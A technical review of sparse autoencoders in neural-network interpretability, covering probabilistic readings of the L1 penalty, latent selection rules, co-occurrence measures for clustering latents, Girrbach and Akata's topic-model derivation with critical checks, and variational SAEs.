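# Probabilistic Models of Sparse Autoencoder Latents and the Clustering of Learned Features

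## Sparse autoencoders, distributions over latents, and measures of co-occurrence

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of the larger network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. The SAE learns a large set of directions and expresses each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The latents are the coefficients on these directions, and most are zero for any given token. Interpretability researchers read the nonzero latents as a rough account of what the larger network represents at that token.

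Some researchers treat latents as random variables and study what distribution they follow. Others group latents that fire on the same tokens or have similar directions, hoping to learn something from the group that the individual latents don't show. In both cases, it is hard to know what causes a pattern. Latents may be associated because the network organises its representations that way, because certain things often appear together in text, or because of how the SAE divided the activations. Counts of co-firing can look the same whichever of these is the cause.

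### From neurons to latents

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) calls such neurons polysemantic and describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties, called features, than it has neurons. This is possible if each feature has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and only a few features are present at once.

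Forcing the network itself to be sparser does not ensure that each neuron responds to only one feature. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to more than one feature. They therefore trained a second network on the activations of the unmodified language model.

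That second network has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes the latents, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of x:

a = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Wa + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is a decoder direction, the vector that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and the columns together form the dictionary. There are usually many more columns than x has entries. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors. Recovering 131,072 latent values from 512 activations requires assuming that nearly all the latent values are zero.

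Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents times a constant λ, which pushes latents towards zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that ReLU alone would not do this, because it removes negative values but leaves small positive ones.

Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents, whose average over tokens is the L0 of the SAE. But this count changes in whole-number steps and so provides no useful gradient, which is why the L1 penalty is used instead. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note two problems with the L1 penalty in *Jumping Ahead*. First, it penalises the size of active latents as well as their number, so their values come out too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Second, halving every latent and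 doubling every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual fix for this second problem is to hold each decoder direction at length one.

Whether latents match features is a separate question. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. SAEs have since had mixed results in practice. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts that researchers had named beforehand, or at steering a model towards them. They argue that SAEs do better at finding concepts that nobody had specified. Clustering latents is exploratory in the same way, so there is rarely a known correct grouping to check the clusters against.

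### Choosing which latents stay on

Newer SAEs drop the L1 penalty and use other rules to decide which latents are active.

- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted for language models, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- **BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so one token can use more than k latents and another fewer.
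- **JumpReLU**, the rule of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, keeps a latent only where the encoder's value for it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for that latent.

JumpReLU SAEs train directly on L0, the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient because L0 has no useful gradient of its own. After training, a BatchTopK SAE also uses a threshold, the same one for all latents, so that the latents active on one token don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. Letting the number of active latents vary between tokens matters because Bussmann and colleagues found only one on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

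### The L1 penalty as a prior

The L1 penalty has a probabilistic reading that is older than SAEs. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, set it out for sparse coding, the method from which SAEs descend. Suppose that the latents take random values and that the activation vector is the resulting sum of decoder directions plus Gaussian noise (leaving out the constant b):

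x = Wa + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose also that each latent is nonnegative and follows, independently of the others, an exponential distribution of rate β:

p(aᵢ) = β exp(−βaᵢ) for aᵢ ≥ 0

This is the prior, the distribution that the model assigns to latents before it sees an activation vector. The average latent is 1/β, so a high rate means that small values are the rule. (Bengio and colleagues use the Laplace distribution, which is the same curve mirrored on the negative side.) By Bayes' rule, the distribution over latents given x, the posterior, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

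p(a | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − Wa‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−β Σᵢ aᵢ)

The single most probable setting of the latents is the MAP estimate (for maximum a posteriori). To find it, take the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and minimise:

‖x − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β Σᵢ aᵢ

Multiplying by 2σ² does not move the minimum and gives

‖x − Wa‖² + 2σ²β Σᵢ aᵢ

which is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β. More noise, or a prior on smaller latents, means a heavier penalty. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reach the same kind of objective by way of a topic model.

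On this reading, shrinkage is the effect of an exponential prior on the estimate, as an example with one latent shows. Let the latent's decoder direction have length one, and let p be the projection of x onto it. The minimum is then at a = p − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With σ² = 0.5 and β = 2, λ is 2, so a projection of 3 gives a latent of 2 and a projection of 0.8 gives exactly 0.

The algebra is exact, but it applies only loosely to a trained SAE. An SAE's encoder computes the latents for each token in one pass instead of searching for the best ones. This shortcut is called amortised inference, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result can fall short of the true optimum. Bricken and colleagues accepted this partly for speed and partly because a stronger search might recover features from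 the activations that the language model itself cannot use. Standard statistical practice would also fit the dictionary W by averaging over all plausible settings of the latents, whereas sparse coding fits it to the single best one. Finally, Bengio and colleagues cite Rémi Gribonval's objection that other Bayesian interpretations are compatible with the same training criterion. The penalty therefore does not prove that anyone assumed an exponential prior, and we can say little more than that an SAE behaves as if it had one.

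### What the prior leaves out

Under the exponential prior, the probability of a set of latents is the product of their separate probabilities, so learning that one latent is on doesn't change the probability that any other is on. This is plainly wrong as a description of language, since a latent for legal citations and a latent for the names of courts ought to occur together.

The priors implied by the other selection rules also cannot express that some latents belong together. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives the prior for each type of SAE. For TopK, every set of k latents is equally likely. For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the number of active latents varies, but all sets of the same size are equally likely. TopK latents are not strictly independent, because each active latent takes one of only k places. With 12,288 latents and k = 32, a size that Bussmann and colleagues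 used, the probability that two given latents fire together is about 3 per cent below the product of their separate probabilities. This reduction is the same for every pair, so it does not distinguish latents that belong together from those that do not.

Independence also holds across tokens, because the loss is a sum over tokens. Mencattini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for images, showing that randomly rearranging an image's patches, along with their latents, does not change the loss.

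Real activations, however, depend on their context. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation vector. Any 500 vectors would explain some of that variance, and they plot a baseline for comparison. They also found that activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, while an SAE's prior has the same number of active latents throughout. In a vision model, Mencattini and colleagues showed that a patch's true neighbours predict it better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

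Mencattini and colleagues built a prior in which neighbouring patches tend to share latents. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on synthetic data, but this is close to what one would expect, because the data had the same structure as the prior. The gain in interpretability on DINOv2, a real vision model, is stronger evidence that the prior helps, though reconstruction was somewhat worse. This evidence all concerns dependence between positions in a text or an image. Clustering mostly relies on dependence between two latents on the same token, which has to be measured separately.

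### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

"The distribution of a latent" can mean the prior, the posterior for one token, or the observed distribution of its activations over a corpus. In the one-latent example, the prior is exponential with rate 2 for every token. The posterior for the token with projection 0.8 is a bell curve centred at −0.2 with the part below zero removed. It peaks at 0, the MAP estimate, but its mean is about 0.5. The observed distribution is the histogram of the latent's activations when the SAE is run over many tokens. For most latents, it consists largely of zeros.

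An exponential distribution almost never produces an exact zero. The zeros in a histogram of SAE activations come from taking the peak of the posterior or from a selection rule, so the histogram does not show the shape of the prior. If the model were correct, averaging the posteriors over all tokens would recover the prior, but a histogram of their peaks would not.

Dependence between latents requires the same care. Independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is observed, which statisticians call explaining away. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a householder who fears a burglary when the alarm goes off, then hears on the radio that there was a small earthquake of the kind that has set off the alarm before. A burglary is now much less likely, even though earthquakes and burglaries are independent.

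Overlapping decoder directions produce the same effect in the model above. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.9, either latent can account for most of what the other would, and their posterior correlation is −0.9 wherever both are well above zero. An accurate MAP estimate will tend to switch on one and leave the other off. Two latents may therefore fire together less often than chance only because their decoder directions are similar, whatever the text contains. The strength of this effect in a real SAE depends on its encoder, which has to approximate in one pass what sparse coding does by repeated search.

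### Two alternatives to a single best value

A variational autoencoder keeps an approximate posterior where an ordinary SAE keeps one number. For each latent its encoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, the model samples a value from the Gaussian with that mean and spread, and the decoder reconstructs x from the sample. The training loss adds to the reconstruction error a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term for one latent is

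½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The KL term is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, in which case the latent's distribution is the same for every token and carries no information about x. A latent with m = 2 and s = 0.5 has a KL term of about 2.3. The KL term therefore penalizes latents for carrying information about x. But a Gaussian gives no probability to exactly zero and allows negative values, so a variational autoencoder's latents are not sparse unless something else makes them so.

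A spike-and-slab distribution sets a latent to exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise draws its value from a continuous distribution (the slab). It therefore models whether a latent is on separately from how strongly it is on, which the exponential prior does not. The priors that Lubana and colleagues derive for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU have roughly this form, with a flat slab, though the SAEs themselves never compute a probability that a latent is off.

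### Measuring co-occurrence

Two latents co-occur when both are active on the same token, or in the same stretch of text where a study counts that way. Suppose that over N tokens the first fires on n₁, the second on n₂, and both on n₁₂. If they fired independently, the expected number of shared tokens would be

n₁n₂ / N

This is the independence baseline, and a raw count means little without it. Jaccard similarity divides the tokens where both fire by the tokens where at least one does:

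J = n₁₂ / (n₁ + n₂ − n₁₂)

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables:

φ = (N n₁₂ − n₁n₂) / √(n₁ n₂ (N − n₁)(N − n₂))

It is zero at the independence baseline and negative below it. Three pairs of latents over 10,000 tokens show how the measures come apart.

| Pair | First fires on | Second fires on | Both fire on | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
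| (a) | 200 | 100 | 60 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| (b) | 5,000 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| (c) | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Pairs (a) and (b) each share 60 tokens, and in both pairs the first latent is on for 60 per cent of the tokens where the second is on. But the first latent of pair (b) fires on half of all tokens, so we would expect 50 shared tokens by chance, compared with 2 in pair (a). Jaccard and phi are both higher for pair (a), though Jaccard reflects the difference only indirectly, because the frequent latent in pair (b) increases its denominator.

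Jaccard can be misleadingly high for unrelated latents that fire often. If two such latents each fire on 5,000 of the 10,000 tokens, they share 2,500 by chance, so Jaccard is 2,500 / 7,500, or 0.33. That is higher than for pair (a), even though phi is zero. Very frequent latents are rare. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that in SAEs with about 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06 per cent fire on more than a tenth of tokens, which is at most about 80 latents. But each of these co-occurs with many others, and an algorithm that works from raw counts could easily build its clusters around them.

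Pair (c) consists of a general latent and a specific one, such as latents for animals and horses. Every token that activates the specific latent also activates the general one, which is the strongest relation a specific latent can have to a more common one. The pair's Jaccard index is 0.05. Its phi coefficient is 0.21, which is half the value for pair (a) but the maximum possible at these two firing rates. Both measures are symmetric, but the relation is not, since the specific latent fires with probability only 0.05 when the general one does. Finding hierarchies therefore requires computing the two conditional probabilities separately. Even then, feature absorption may hide the relation in a real SAE, because the general latent can fail to fire on tokens where the specific one represents the general feature in its place.

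Phi measures the size of an association, not the strength of the evidence for it. In pair (b), the excess of 10 tokens over chance is about two standard deviations. With the same proportions over ten million tokens, the excess would be more than 60 standard deviations, but phi would still be 0.02. In a large enough corpus, nearly every pair of latents will show a statistically significant difference from the baseline. The usual test also overstates the evidence because it assumes that tokens are independent draws, which the findings of Lubana and colleagues on context contradict.

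All of these measures treat a latent as either on or off, so a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. A ReLU SAE leaves many small positive values that count as firing, whereas Gao and colleagues observe that TopK in effect clamps small activations to zero. ReLU and TopK SAEs can therefore give different co-occurrence counts for the same text and network.

### Two meanings of "similar"

A cluster is a set of latents that an algorithm has grouped, and it may have no meaningful interpretation. Clustering by co-occurrence scores every pair of latents with a measure such as Jaccard or phi and groups those that fire together. Clustering by decoder direction compares the columns of W, usually by cosine similarity, and groups latents that add similar vectors to the reconstruction. This second method requires no text once the SAE is trained.

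Latents with similar decoder directions need not fire together, and latents that fire together need not have similar directions. A latent for Monday and one for Tuesday might well have similar decoder directions, because both contribute whatever the network represents about weekdays, yet hardly ever fire on the same token. A latent for recipes and one for numerals may fire together throughout a cookbook but have nearly perpendicular directions. The overlap effect described above adds to the disagreement, since similar directions can make co-firing rarer. Girrbach and Akata instead represent each latent by the words associated with it and group the latents with k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors among a chosen number of centres. They suggest using decoder directions where no word vectors are available.

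Whether latents are clustered by co-occurrence or by decoder direction affects what a cluster can be evidence of. Running the same SAE on legal contracts instead of news may change the co-occurrence clusters but not the decoder clusters, because decoder directions are fixed after training. Co-occurrence clusters are therefore more likely to reflect patterns specific to the text. Decoder directions still belong to the SAE and not to the network, and an SAE with a different dictionary size or selection rule can produce different clusters of either kind.

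## The sparse autoencoder derived as a topic model

One way to read the L1 penalty is as an exponential prior on each latent. Girrbach and Akata derive the same penalty from a topic model, a statistical model in which each document is a mix of themes shared across the whole collection. They interpret each latent as a topic and its activation as the amount of that topic in a document. Their SAEs therefore take a single embedding vector summarising each document or image, whereas the SAEs described so far take one activation vector per token.

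### Latent Dirichlet Allocation

Girrbach and Akata start from Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan brought to text analysis in 2003. LDA is a recipe for generating documents. Each of its K topics is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so a genetics topic gives high probability to words such as "gene" and "DNA". To generate a document, the model goes through these steps:

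1. Draw the document's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the number of words from a Poisson distribution.
3. For each word, draw a topic according to θ, then draw the word from that topic's distribution.

A Dirichlet distribution generates lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, and it has one parameter αₖ for each topic. When every αₖ is 1, all possible lists are equally likely. When the parameters are well below 1, a few topics usually account for most of the total.

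Fitting LDA means finding the topics and proportions that best account for the words in a real collection of documents, regardless of word order. Suppose a document is 70 per cent genetics and 30 per cent disease, and "gene" has probability 0.05 in the first topic and 0.01 in the second. Each word in the document is then "gene" with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.038. The document's expected word counts are a weighted sum of topics, much as an SAE's reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions.

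### From words to embeddings

Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model keeps this recipe but replaces each word with a vector:

1. Draw θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as before.
2. Draw the number of contributions N from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ, a direction wₙ from a Gaussian centred on that topic's mean direction μₖ, and a strength gₙ from a Gamma distribution.
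4. Add up the contributions and some Gaussian noise to get the document's embedding D:

D = Σₙ gₙwₙ + ε

The Gamma distribution is defined on the positive numbers and has shape r, rate β and mean r/β. With shape 1, it is the exponential distribution. LDA has no counterpart to strength. The continuous model needs it because the proportions in θ sum to one, so they could not by themselves combine a finite set of directions to reach every point in the embedding space.

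### The limit that produces the L1 penalty

To derive an SAE from this model, Girrbach and Akata first shrink the spread of each Gaussian to zero, so that every contribution from topic k points exactly along μₖ and only the topic's total strength matters. They also assume that the topics' total strengths are independent given θ, which the Poisson draw in step 2 already guarantees. Finally, they let the expected number of contributions ρ grow without bound while the shape r shrinks to zero, with ρr approaching a constant κ.

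In this limit, the total strength of topic k follows a Gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and rate β. For example, when κ = 2, β = 1 and half of a document is about topic k, setting ρ = 10 and r = 0.2 gives the topic five contributions on average, each with mean strength 0.2. Setting ρ = 10,000 and r = 0.0002 gives it 5,000 on average, each with mean strength 0.0002. The mean total is 1 in both cases, but the chance that the topic receives no contribution falls from 0.7 per cent to practically zero, and the distribution of the total approaches an exponential.

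Let s be the total strength of all topics together. It follows a Gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β, and the topics' shares of s follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κθₖ. If κ is large, these shares stay close to θ, so Girrbach and Akata put θ in their place:

D = sWθ + ε

The columns of W are the topic directions μₖ. Writing a = sθ turns this into D = Wa + ε, which is the SAE's decoder plus noise. Since the proportions sum to one, the latents sum to s. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

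‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

Setting κ = 1 removes the third term, and setting every αₖ to 1 removes the fourth. This leaves the reconstruction error plus β times the sum of the latents, which is the SAE objective with an L1 penalty.

### Checking the derivation

The checks that follow are not Girrbach and Akata's own, though they start from the same equations.

The derivation needs κ to be large so that θ can stand in for the topics' actual shares, but then sets κ to 1. For a document split evenly between two topics, the first topic's share falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95 per cent of the time when κ = 100. When κ = 1, that happens only 13 per cent of the time, and the share is more likely to be near 0 or 1. One could skip the limit and assume D = sWθ + ε with κ = 1, but then the equation is no longer derived from the many small contributions.

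Another difficulty is that the peak of a probability density depends on the variables used to describe it. Girrbach and Akata find the most probable s and θ, while an SAE outputs a. Converting a density over (s, θ) into a density over a means dividing by s to the power K − 1, because the latent vectors with a given total spread over a larger region as the total grows. With uniform Dirichlet parameters, the negative log prior on the latents becomes

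βs + (K − κ) log s + constant

The penalty reduces to L1 alone only if κ = K, in which case the latents are exactly the independent exponential variables of the older reading. With κ = 1, the penalty also includes (K − 1) log s, which goes to minus infinity as s approaches zero, so the most probable setting of the latents is all zeros, whatever the embedding. Minimizing the SAE objective therefore gives a MAP estimate of the total strength and the topic mix, but not of the latents.

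Setting κ = K does not fix both problems, even though K is large (Girrbach and Akata's SAEs have 3,072 latents). Under a uniform Dirichlet, a typical topic's proportion is about 1/K, so κθₖ is about 1 and the topic's total strength varies by as much as its mean. The topic's actual share is therefore still a poor match for θₖ.

The uniform Dirichlet also describes documents poorly. With 3,072 topics, the largest topic in a document would make up only 0.28 per cent of the total on average, so a typical document would be spread thinly across nearly all the topics. Users of LDA generally want a few topics to dominate each document, and Girrbach and Akata note that αₖ below 1 would favour this. That choice adds a term to the objective that ordinary SAEs do not have. The L1 objective therefore matches a topic model that few people would choose for real text, so the match is weak evidence that trained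 latents are topics.

### Why this prior cannot form groups

If κ = K, the latents are independent and their correlation is zero. If κ = 1, every pair of latents has the same positive correlation,

(K − 1) / (3K − 1)

which is 0.2 for two latents and very close to 1/3 for 3,072. The correlation comes from s, which scales all the latents of a document up or down together. It also depends on having put θ in place of the topics' actual shares. Without that step the correlation at κ = 1 is −1/(K² + 2K − 1), which is practically zero for a dictionary of any size.

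In each case the number is the same for the pair "legal citations and court names" as for the pair "legal citations and recipes". The prior is exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the latents leaves it unchanged, so it contains no information about which latents belong together. Unequal values of αₖ would make some topics more common than others, but the model would still have no parameter for any particular pair of topics.

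LDA has the same limitation, and Blei and Lafferty (2007) proposed a remedy in *A correlated topic model of Science*. They point out that dividing K independent Gamma variables by their sum produces a Dirichlet draw, so the topic proportions are almost independent, with only a slight negative correlation because they must sum to one. An article about genetics is more likely to also be about disease than about X-ray astronomy, but LDA cannot represent this.

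Their correlated topic model (which shares the abbreviation CTM with the continuous one) draws a list of K numbers η from a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix Σ, then converts them to proportions:

θₖ = exp(ηₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

The result is a logistic-normal distribution, and Σ has a separate entry for every pair of topics. Suppose each η has mean 0 and variance 1, genetics and disease have correlation 0.8, and astronomy is uncorrelated with both. In a document where genetics has η = 2, the expected η is 1.6 for disease and 0 for astronomy, so the share of disease is typically about five times that of astronomy. Under a Dirichlet, the ratio of disease to astronomy would not depend on the share of genetics.

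Blei and Lafferty compared the two models on 1,452 articles that *Science* published in 1960. LDA fitted held-out articles best with around 30 topics. The correlated model fitted them better at every number of topics, and its fit kept improving until about 90. Its advantage was clearest when the models had seen only a few words of an article, where its perplexity, the effective number of equally likely words, was lower by nearly 200, or roughly 10 per cent. Blei and Lafferty also fitted 100 topics to 16,351 articles from the 1990s and drew a graph that linked two topics only if they remained related after allowing for all the others. The genetics topics formed one cluster.

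Applying this prior to an SAE would not be straightforward. A covariance matrix for 100 topics has 5,050 distinct entries, while one for 3,072 latents has 4.7 million. The logistic normal also never produces a proportion of exactly zero, so it would have to be modified to describe sparse latents. Priors that switch off whole groups of latents are an alternative. Even a successful fit would mostly describe the collection it was fitted to. For example, genetics and disease occur together in *Science* articles, but the same topics might be unrelated in another journal.

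### What the appendix adds on TopK

In the limit behind the L1 penalty, every topic with a positive proportion receives some strength, so none of these topics has a strength of exactly zero. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, Girrbach and Akata keep the number of contributions finite in an appendix. Topic k then receives no contributions with probability exp(−ρθₖ), which gives its strength a spike-and-slab distribution. For example, a topic with 0.05 expected contributions is off in about 95 per cent of documents and has a continuous positive strength in the rest.

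Finding the exact MAP estimate would require searching all possible sets of active latents. Girrbach and Akata treat the TopK encoder's choice as an approximation that gives every set of k latents the same penalty. This approximation drops the original prior's information about how common each topic is and how strong it tends to be. Their argument therefore shows that TopK is compatible with the topic model, but does not derive TopK from it.

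The two results also rely on opposite conditions, since the L1 derivation lets ρ go to infinity, while the appendix places TopK where ρ is small and only a few topics contribute. Another problem is that the scale used to measure the latents can change which set is most probable, because the term for an inactive latent is the negative log of a probability and the term for an active one is the negative log of a density.

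### How SAE-TM groups latents

Since the prior contains no groups, Girrbach and Akata form them after training, in a procedure they call SAE-TM. The SAE stays frozen throughout.

They first fit a word distribution to each latent. A document's latents, divided by their sum, serve as its topic proportions θₖ, and the probability of a word w in that document is

0.3 × P₀(w) + 0.7 × Σₖ θₖBₖ(w)

P₀ is the overall frequency of the word, which accounts for common words that belong to no topic, and Bₖ is the word distribution of latent k. Fitting adjusts the Bₖ to maximize the probability of the observed words, giving more weight to words that appear in few documents. For images, the words come from captions that a vision-language model writes.

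Next, they represent each latent by the average embedding of its most probable words, weighted by Bₖ, using only the top words that together make up 90 per cent of the distribution. The embeddings come from a standard model such as word2vec or GloVe. K-means then divides the latents into as many groups as the user wants, and frequent latents have more influence on the positions of the centres.

The last step merges the word distributions within each group, weighting each latent by its average share across documents. If two latents have average shares of 0.03 and 0.01 and give "court" probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, the merged topic gives it a probability of (0.03 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.02) / 0.04, or 0.08. Changing the number of topics is more convenient than in models that need retraining, because only the clustering and merging have to be repeated.

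These clusters depend on the collection's vocabulary and on word embeddings from another model. Two latents associated with similar words can end up in the same cluster even if they are never active on the same document and their decoder directions are not similar. SAE-TM's clusters are therefore poor evidence about how the embedding model organises its representations.

*Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) also combines sparse autoencoders with topic models, but it fits the topic model to the autoencoder's latents. In its mechanistic LDA, latents replace words, so a topic is a distribution over latents. The model counts a latent on a token when its activation exceeds the 80th percentile of its nonzero values, adds up the counts for each document and fits ordinary LDA. Latents get high weight in the same topic because they fire in the same documents, so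 the method clusters them by co-occurrence. The topics still have a Dirichlet prior and are nearly independent of one another, but the groups of latents within them come from a fitted model.

### Results for SAE-TM

In the version of their paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Girrbach and Akata compare SAE-TM with eight neural topic models. Two, CombinedTM and FASTopic, also take embeddings as input, and the other six work from word counts. The text collections range in size from 18,846 newsgroup posts to about 1.2 million tweets, and include film reviews, restaurant reviews and news stories. Girrbach and Akata trained a separate SAE with an L1 penalty for each collection.

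They measured coherence in two ways, both with the language model Phi-4 as judge. In intruder detection, the judge is given five of a topic's top 20 words and one word from another topic, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 16.7 per cent of the time. The judge also rated the relatedness of the top 20 words from 0 to 100. Diversity is the average distance between topics, where distance is how far the word embeddings of one topic's top words would have to move to match another's. The table shows averages over the five text collections for SAE-TM and three of the stronger baselines.

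| Model | Intruder, 50 topics | Intruder, 500 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Rating, 500 topics | Diversity, 50 topics | Diversity, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54.3 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 3.67 | 3.57 |
| TSCTM | 44.6 | 21.7 | 69.8 | 17.7 | 3.87 | 3.70 |
| CombinedTM | 40.9 | 31.8 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| AVITM | 38.7 | 31.1 | 69.1 | 59.6 | 3.36 | 3.13 |

SAE-TM has the highest average coherence at every number of topics and comes second in diversity. Its rating falls by only six points between 50 and 500 topics, while TSCTM's drops sharply.

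The averages obscure some failures among the baselines. On tweets with 50 topics, CombinedTM scores 16.8 on intruder detection, which is what guessing would give, and its diversity of 0.40 suggests that it learned nearly the same topic repeatedly. Without the tweets, its average at 50 topics is 46.9 against 54.0 for SAE-TM, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 7. On the restaurant reviews, CombinedTM beats SAE-TM at intruder detection for every number of topics except 300, where CombinedTM fails badly. SAE-TM's diversity ranking also depends on the measure. It comes fourth or fifth of the nine models when Girrbach and Akata count the share of unique words among the topics' top words.

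On three image collections, SAE-TM again has the best average coherence, but with 50 topics it only narrowly beats CombinedTM at intruder detection, 42.6 to 42.3. Its diversity on these collections ranks fourth at best. Girrbach and Akata suggest that some latents represent visual properties that are hard to put into words, so these latents end up attached to common words instead.

It is hard to tell how much of the coherence comes from the SAE. The merging step groups latents whose words have similar embeddings, so a judge looking for related words will tend to approve of the result. Applying the same steps to a dictionary from another method would separate the SAE's contribution from the merging step's, but Girrbach and Akata do not report such a comparison.

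Girrbach and Akata's relevance test casts more doubt on the idea that a latent's activation measures a theme. They showed Phi-4 a document and two topics, one that SAE-TM marked as active and one it marked as inactive, and asked whether each was relevant. Phi-4 accepted only 38.3 per cent of the active topics. This was still better than the 29.0 per cent for AVITM, the best baseline, and broad topics are hard to match to a single document. They acknowledge that activation strength does not always track a topic's importance.

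The topics capture known differences between collections. Girrbach and Akata trained an SAE once and reused it to compare four image datasets with more than 30 million images in total. ImageNet had more animals and plants and fewer people than the three datasets collected from the web, as expected from its balanced list of object classes. In 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints, domestic scenes became less common after 1780–1804, and landscapes were much more common in the twentieth century.

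### Themes or directions for steering

Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to a network's activations to change its output. Girrbach and Akata argue that latents are themes that together account for an embedding, so single latents may be less suited to steering. They support this by citing others' poor results from steering with SAEs.

The mathematics does not support this conclusion. In D = Wa + ε, increasing a latent moves the embedding by the same amount along the latent's decoder direction, which is how steering with an SAE works. The topic model describes how embeddings arise but does not cover what a network does with them afterwards. The effect of adding a direction depends on the later layers, so only an experiment can show whether it changes a model's output in a useful way. Girrbach and Akata did not run one, and the models that produced their embeddings do not generate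 text. The reported failures of steering are real evidence, but the topic-model reading is only one possible explanation for them. A latent could also steer badly because it matches the network's own feature poorly.

There is also reason to doubt that every latent is a theme. Before fitting topics, Zheng and colleagues use a language model to discard latents that are irrelevant to any topic, such as those for low-level grammar. A latent that responds to a grammatical construction on individual tokens is hard to describe as a theme. An embedding of a whole document probably contains less grammatical information, which would make the topic interpretation more natural for Girrbach and Akata's SAEs than for those trained on a language model's token activations. But Girrbach and Akata accept that document embeddings also carry sentiment, length and style, and that some latents may represent these.

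Zheng and colleagues also build a steering vector for each topic and report that these vectors control the text a language model generates without loss of quality. A topic covers many latents, so this result is consistent with Girrbach and Akata's narrower suggestion that steering with one latent at a time gives poor control. But it counts against treating themes and steering directions as alternatives, because the same groups of latents serve as both.

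## The variational sparse autoencoder, which gives every latent a Gaussian distribution

A variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE) gives each latent a Gaussian distribution on every token and samples the latent's value from it, whereas the topic-model derivation ends with a single number for each latent. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this randomness does not lead to a better dictionary. Their vSAE with a fixed variance is a TopK SAE with one extra penalty. When the variance is learned, the vSAE reconstructs activations far worse than a TopK SAE.

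The paper first appeared in September 2025, and Baker and Li have since revised it. A month earlier, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) published a post describing their original motivation and an earlier set of results, which they explained differently.

### How a vSAE computes its latents

The encoder computes a mean and a variance for each latent from the activation vector x. *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, a log of early experiments with the method, gives the formulas:

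μ = E(x − b) + c

log σ² = V(x − b) + v

V and v are a second set of encoder weights that serve only for the variance. In the code that Baker and Li released, a ReLU then sets negative means to zero. Next, the model adds noise to every mean:

z = μ + σε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

TopK keeps the k largest entries of z, and the decoder reconstructs x from them. Because the noise comes before the selection, it affects which latents are on as well as their values. Suppose only one of the k places is left for two latents with means of 0.5 and 0.4. Without noise, TopK always keeps the first. If σ is 0.2 for both, it keeps the second instead about 36 per cent of the time.

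The loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL term of a variational autoencoder:

‖x − x̂‖² + β × ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

Here β is a weight the researcher chooses and is unrelated to the rate of the exponential prior. Like the exponential prior, the standard Gaussian prior contains no information about which latents belong together.

A Gaussian prior does not make latents sparse, so the model needs TopK. In the runs without TopK in *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, all 8,192 latents stayed active despite large changes to the training settings. The same happened with Laplace and spike-and-slab priors. The log's author thought code changes would probably fix this, so these runs are weak evidence against the priors themselves.

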